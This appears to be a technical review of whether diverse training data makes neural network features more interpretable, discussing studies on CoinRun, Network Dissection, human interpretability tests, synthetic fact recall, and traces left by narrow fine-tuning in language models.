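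A defender of the diversity hypothesis could plausibly argue that Sokoban training was diverse at the level of plans, since every puzzle needs a different one, even though the rules stayed the same. But the same argument should apply to CoinRun, where every layout needs a different sequence of jumps. Sokoban may simply demand more planning than CoinRun.

The Sokoban network had other advantages. Each square of the board is a single pixel whose color identifies its contents, so recognizing objects takes almost no work. The layers keep the shape of the board, which makes it easy to see what a channel represents at each square. The researchers did not train a version on only 100 puzzles, so nobody knows how much the variety contributed. Such a version would be a useful test, because the channel labels already have precise definitions that a program can check.

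### Clusters of states in Procgen

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, studied agents that play four Procgen games, including CoinRun. They looked for groups of similar game states instead of single features. They added a network module that places each state on a two-dimensional map and assigns it to one of eight clusters.

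In Ninja, a platform game with a mushroom at the far right, one cluster contained high jumps and another contained walking toward the mushroom. Fifteen people watched clips from clusters in three games and rated three statements from 1 to 5, including that the clips in a cluster consistently showed the same skill. The average ratings for the three games were between 4.1 and 4.5.

The module helped to create the clusters, although the researchers present them as a natural property of such agents. It was active during training and encouraged tighter clusters, and the policy received the cluster number as an input. When the researchers used a standard method to map the states of a CoinRun agent without the module, they found no clear clusters.

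The clusters did expose an error like the one in CoinRun. The Ninja agent's "approach the mushroom" cluster depended on the wall at the right edge, not on the mushroom. In one episode, the agent was in this cluster while it walked back and forth on a ledge with no mushroom in view. The goal and the wall normally appear together in both games, so a description that fits ordinary play can name the wrong one.

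All of these agents trained on the full range of easy levels, so the study has no comparison with less varied training. Repeating it with 100 levels would be easy, but the module should be added only after training, because it might otherwise produce tidy clusters even in an agent that memorized its levels.

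## Does the pattern hold in image and language models?

Hilton and colleagues left open whether the diversity hypothesis holds outside reinforcement learning. In image models, larger and broader training sets have not reliably made features easier to read. In small language models, varied training produces features that work in new contexts, but nobody has checked whether people can read them. Researchers can also learn a lot about a language model with very narrow training, although more about the topic of the training than about how the model works.

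### Counting units that match a concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured readability without asking people to judge each unit. They collected images with labels, mostly pixel by pixel, for more than 1,000 concepts, from colors to whole scenes. For each channel of a network, they marked the area M where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then compared M with the area L covered by each concept:

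IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The score's numerator is the number of pixels that lie in both areas, and the denominator is the number that lie in at least one, counted over all the images. A channel counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two areas of 100 pixels each only have to share 8. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector in it.

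Networks trained on Places, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and coasts, had detectors for more concepts than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet, even though ImageNet has 1,000 categories and the two versions of Places have only 205 and 365. Bau and colleagues suggest that training on scenes leads networks to develop object detectors because each scene contains several objects. This fits the idea that diversity has to be judged against what the task requires.

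*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same project, comes closer to changing only the data. The researchers took a network trained on ImageNet and continued training it on Places. The number of objects with a detector fell at first and then kept rising. When they went from Places to ImageNet instead, the number slowly dropped. In each case, a little over half of the 256 channels kept their concept. Others changed to suit the new images. For example, a dog detector became a horse detector, probably because Places includes pastures and corrals.

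However, a bias in the count could explain part of the difference. Ten detectors for ten breeds of dog count as one concept, or as none if each covers too few of the pixels labeled "dog". Training on ImageNet encourages dog detectors, and several channels became dog detectors when training switched from Places to ImageNet.

The count also depends on whether features line up with single channels. When Bau's team rotated the axes of a layer at random, 80% fewer concepts had a detector. The rotation doesn't affect what the network can do, because the next layer can undo it exactly. Every readable direction was still there but no longer ran along one channel. Batch normalization also reduced the count considerably, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. A low count can therefore mean that features are spread over several channels, even if the network has just as many of them.

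### Asking people

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people could predict what activates units in nine image models. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new images activated it more. When the examples were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine models, compared with 50% for guessing.

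Two of the comparisons varied the training data. For each of two network designs, the researchers compared a version trained on about 1 million ImageNet pictures with one trained on 400 million pictures from the web. They found no practically relevant difference in interpretability. The larger set is surely more varied, so this result counts against the "if" half of the hypothesis. But the web-trained models had also learned a different task, matching pictures to captions, and the test covered single units, which can mix several features.

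An average over a whole network may also hide differences between layers. In both web-trained models, units in later layers were clearly easier to interpret than those in early layers, a pattern that was much weaker in the ImageNet versions. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that very large datasets might make later layers easier to interpret but early layers harder. The diversity hypothesis is compatible with improvement at a single level of abstraction, but it doesn't explain why the early layers should get worse.

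In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) exposed a flaw in the test with a control experiment. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have been guessing, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. They could often rule out the wrong image by working out what the unit does not respond to. In the original study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%, so ViT-B/32 exceeded its control score by more, about 26 percentage points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

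Colin's team therefore designed a different test and applied it to SAE features instead of single units. Participants studied examples of a feature, then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. A score of 50 is chance. In a second task, participants described the feature in their own words, and the researchers measured how similar different people's descriptions were. The analysis covers 377 participants and six transformer models.

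| Model | What it learned from | Score for clicks | Similarity of descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labeled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labeled images | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

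The last four are foundation models, which are meant as a basis for many different tasks and are trained on much larger datasets. All four scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size. Models that performed better on other tasks did not have more interpretable features, whereas in CoinRun generalization and interpretability rose together.

The comparison probably favors ViT-B somewhat, because Colin's team trained the SAEs on ImageNet and chose the features that mattered most for recognizing ImageNet categories. A foundation model may also have readable features for things that ImageNet rarely shows. The models' training objectives differ too, and this seems to matter a great deal. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages features that respond to small areas, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2. Across the six models, features with more concentrated activity were easier for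 people to locate.

Participants felt most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest score for clicks and the least agreement between descriptions. This suggests that researchers can be misled when they simply judge whether a feature makes sense, as Hilton's team did.

### Features that generalize but that people can't see

Hilton and colleagues wondered whether the unreadable features that arise without diversity are related to "non-robust features". Ilyas and colleagues (2019) used this term for patterns that help a network classify ordinary images, including unseen ones, but that an attacker can reverse with changes too small for people to notice. In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs slightly so that a network misclassified them, then relabeled each one with the class the network had mistaken it for. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained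 on these pictures did well on ordinary photographs, so it must have learned useful patterns from the tiny changes.

Non-robust features are a problem for the argument behind the hypothesis, because they generalize but people can't interpret them. They also differ from the background features of the 100-level CoinRun agent, which helped little in new levels. The two may have a common cause, since a network will use any pattern that works on its training distribution, but evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

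Adversarial training adds images altered to fool the network, a specific kind of variety that makes non-robust features unreliable. Zimmermann and colleagues included a ResNet-50 trained this way. When the examples were artificial images optimized to activate a unit, people did significantly better with this network than with the ordinary ResNet-50, and better than with any other model except GoogLeNet.

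Real photographs still helped far more, and with them the differences between models were mostly not significant. Adversarial training seems to have improved the optimized images more than the units themselves. This supports the earlier suspicion that fragile low-level patterns can spoil these images, although adversarial training made no such difference in CoinRun.

### The same facts in more contexts

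For language models, the cleanest experiment on diversity uses artificial text. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of 50 tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Each sequence contained one of 100 "facts", a pair of tokens that always go together, and filler from one of ten templates. Depending on the experiment, the templates differed in the statistics of the filler, the positions of the fact's two tokens, or both.

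The researchers varied diversity by changing how many templates each fact appeared in, from one to nine. Every fact and every template appeared about equally often at each setting, so only the pairings of facts with templates changed. The CoinRun experiment lacks this control.

All the models eventually recalled each fact perfectly in the templates where they had seen it during training. When the position of the facts varied between templates, models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates often failed to recall it in the others, even with more training. When the position was always the same, it was a reliable cue, so low diversity only slowed learning slightly. How much variety a model needs therefore depends on what other cues to the answer are in the data.

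High diversity also slowed learning. After about 3,000 training steps, models with intermediate diversity recalled facts best in new templates, but the models with high diversity had overtaken them by 16,000 steps. A comparison that stops too early could therefore make varied data look harmful.

Behnia's team then tested whether the failures came from the model's features or from its last layer, which turns the final activations into predictions of the next token. They took a model trained with each fact in one template, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer from scratch on data with each fact in nine templates. Performance on new combinations barely improved. When they instead froze the features of a model trained on high-diversity data and retrained its last layer on low-diversity data, performance was perfect. The failures therefore came from the features, since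 a new last layer could not recover what they lacked.

However, performance dropped when the researchers let the good features change during further training on low-diversity data. Further tests showed that the last layer still matters while the features are forming. Copying only the token embeddings or the attention patterns from a good model restored the correct filler and positions, but the researchers also had to copy the last layer to restore the recall of facts.

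This is good evidence for the first step in the argument for the diversity hypothesis, that diversity leads to general features. It also fits the idea that CoinRun agents need to see objects in varied surroundings. But Behnia's team measured whether the features worked in new combinations and did not ask people to interpret them.

### More kinds of things, fewer examples of each

More variety can also increase memorization. Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, trained models that generate three-dimensional objects from text. The training sets were equal in size but drew on 16, 32, 64 or 100 classes of object. They measured memorization by checking whether generated shapes were closer to the training shapes than unseen real shapes were. Memorization increased moderately with the number of classes. The quality of the shapes hardly changed between 32 and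 100 classes, so worse output alone does not explain the increase.

Pu's team note that earlier research on image generators found the opposite, but used at most 2,000 small pictures. Their own result makes sense because, in a dataset of fixed size, going from 16 classes to 100 leaves less than a sixth as many examples per class, on average. Jermyn's experiments with toy networks suggested that a feature has to appear several times before a network learns it in general form. With fewer pictures of chairs, for example, a model has less evidence about what chairs have in common.

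In CoinRun, by contrast, adding levels puts the same few objects in new places. Behnia's team likewise kept the facts the same and varied their contexts. Both changes make it easier for the model to separate an object or fact from its context, whereas adding new classes gives the model more to learn from the same amount of data. The word "diverse" in the hypothesis covers both varied contexts and new classes, which can have opposite effects.

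Another result from Pu's team fits this distinction. They randomly rotated each training shape by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which varied the orientation without adding classes. The model needed 350,000 training steps instead of 200,000, but it memorized less at a similar quality. On their scale, where zero means no sign of memorization and lower numbers mean more, the score improved from −3.12 to −1.66. As with the artificial facts, these experiments measured only the models' output, so the features might follow a different pattern.

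### Traces of narrow training

If a lack of variety makes networks harder to interpret, narrow fine-tuning should make a language model harder to interpret. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found something close to the opposite in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as treating false facts about baking cakes as true or giving risky financial advice.

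To compare a model before and after fine-tuning, the researchers ran both versions on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and subtracted the old activations from the new ones in a middle layer. They averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens, then used a technique that translates activations into likely words to interpret the averages. They also used the averages to steer the model while it wrote. With this steering, one model asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist gave a method for baking cakes instead.

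Minder's team tested how informative these results were by giving them to another language model, the investigator, and asking it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning without seeing the data. The investigator could ask the models five questions, and it identified the purpose in general terms in 30 of the 33 cases (91%). An investigator without the activation results did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. Broad fine-tuning, of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace.

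Minder's team suspect overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing cakes all the time. When the team removed the direction of the average difference, the three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text.

This trace is arguably an interpretable feature, since it is active in almost any text and pushes the model toward a topic people can name. The investigator found it without the training data, so it also passes the stricter test that excluded the memorized scenes in robot models.

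But detecting what a model was trained on is different from interpreting its features. A constant push toward cakes reveals the topic of the data without explaining how the model decides what to write about a particular recipe. Similarly, the smooth value graphs in the CoinRun study could show that an agent had trained on few levels, but they didn't explain its features.

The trace may also be readable because the models had earlier, varied training. Before fine-tuning, they had learned from a huge range of text and presumably already had a representation of cakes, which fine-tuning may only have strengthened. The 100-level CoinRun agent had no such earlier training, so the result is little evidence of what a network learns from narrow data alone.

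### Does unrelated data hide the trace?

Minder's team weakened the traces by mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts made a clear difference, and with equal amounts the investigator could no longer reliably name the topic. This might mean that more variety makes a model less readable, but part of the trace may have disappeared because the models sometimes learned the false facts less well.

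Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this. They trained small language models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they compared models trained with and without an equal amount of unrelated data.

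The main test used a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk much harder to find in two, much easier in two, and made no real difference in four. A second method, which translates activations directly into words, detected the quirk somewhat less often in mixed models, but many of its results were too weak to use. Much of the unrelated data also contained duplicates, so it was less varied than the researchers had intended.

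How a model learns a behavior can matter more to an investigator than how much unrelated material surrounds it. Some models learned a quirk by imitating the answers of another model that already had it. The activation test found the quirk in these models only 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for models trained on the quirk directly.

### Scores that need a baseline

Studies of language models often use automatic scores, because a model can have too many SAE features for people to judge. Usually, one language model writes a description of a feature and another uses that description to predict where the feature is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) reports similar scores for trained language models and untrained models with random weights.

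An SAE can score highly even on a random network because text has structure of its own. The word "coffee" is represented by the same numbers each time it enters the network, so some of the resulting activations will also be similar. An SAE can devote a unit to these activations, and the description "active on the word coffee" will be correct. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network learned the feature, let alone that varied training data produced it.

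Repeating the measurement doesn't solve this problem. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six common tests of SAE quality. The automatic description score changed very little when repeated on the same SAE, but Chanin could not check it against known features because the artificial data used to check other tests contained no natural language. At some settings, two of the tests gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained. The tests' rankings of four SAEs that differed only slightly were almost independent of one another.

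The useful measure for the diversity hypothesis is how much higher a trained network scores than an untrained one with the same design and inputs. Without this comparison, the high shares of interpretable features in the two robot models are hard to evaluate. If an untrained model scored nearly as high, training would account for little of either share.

Hilton's team did not score an untrained agent either, but their CoinRun scores are less exposed to this problem because the raters also asked whether a feature affected the value function in a sensible way. A random network might well have a channel that responds to yellow shapes and therefore to coins, but any rise in its estimate of success when a coin appears would be chance.
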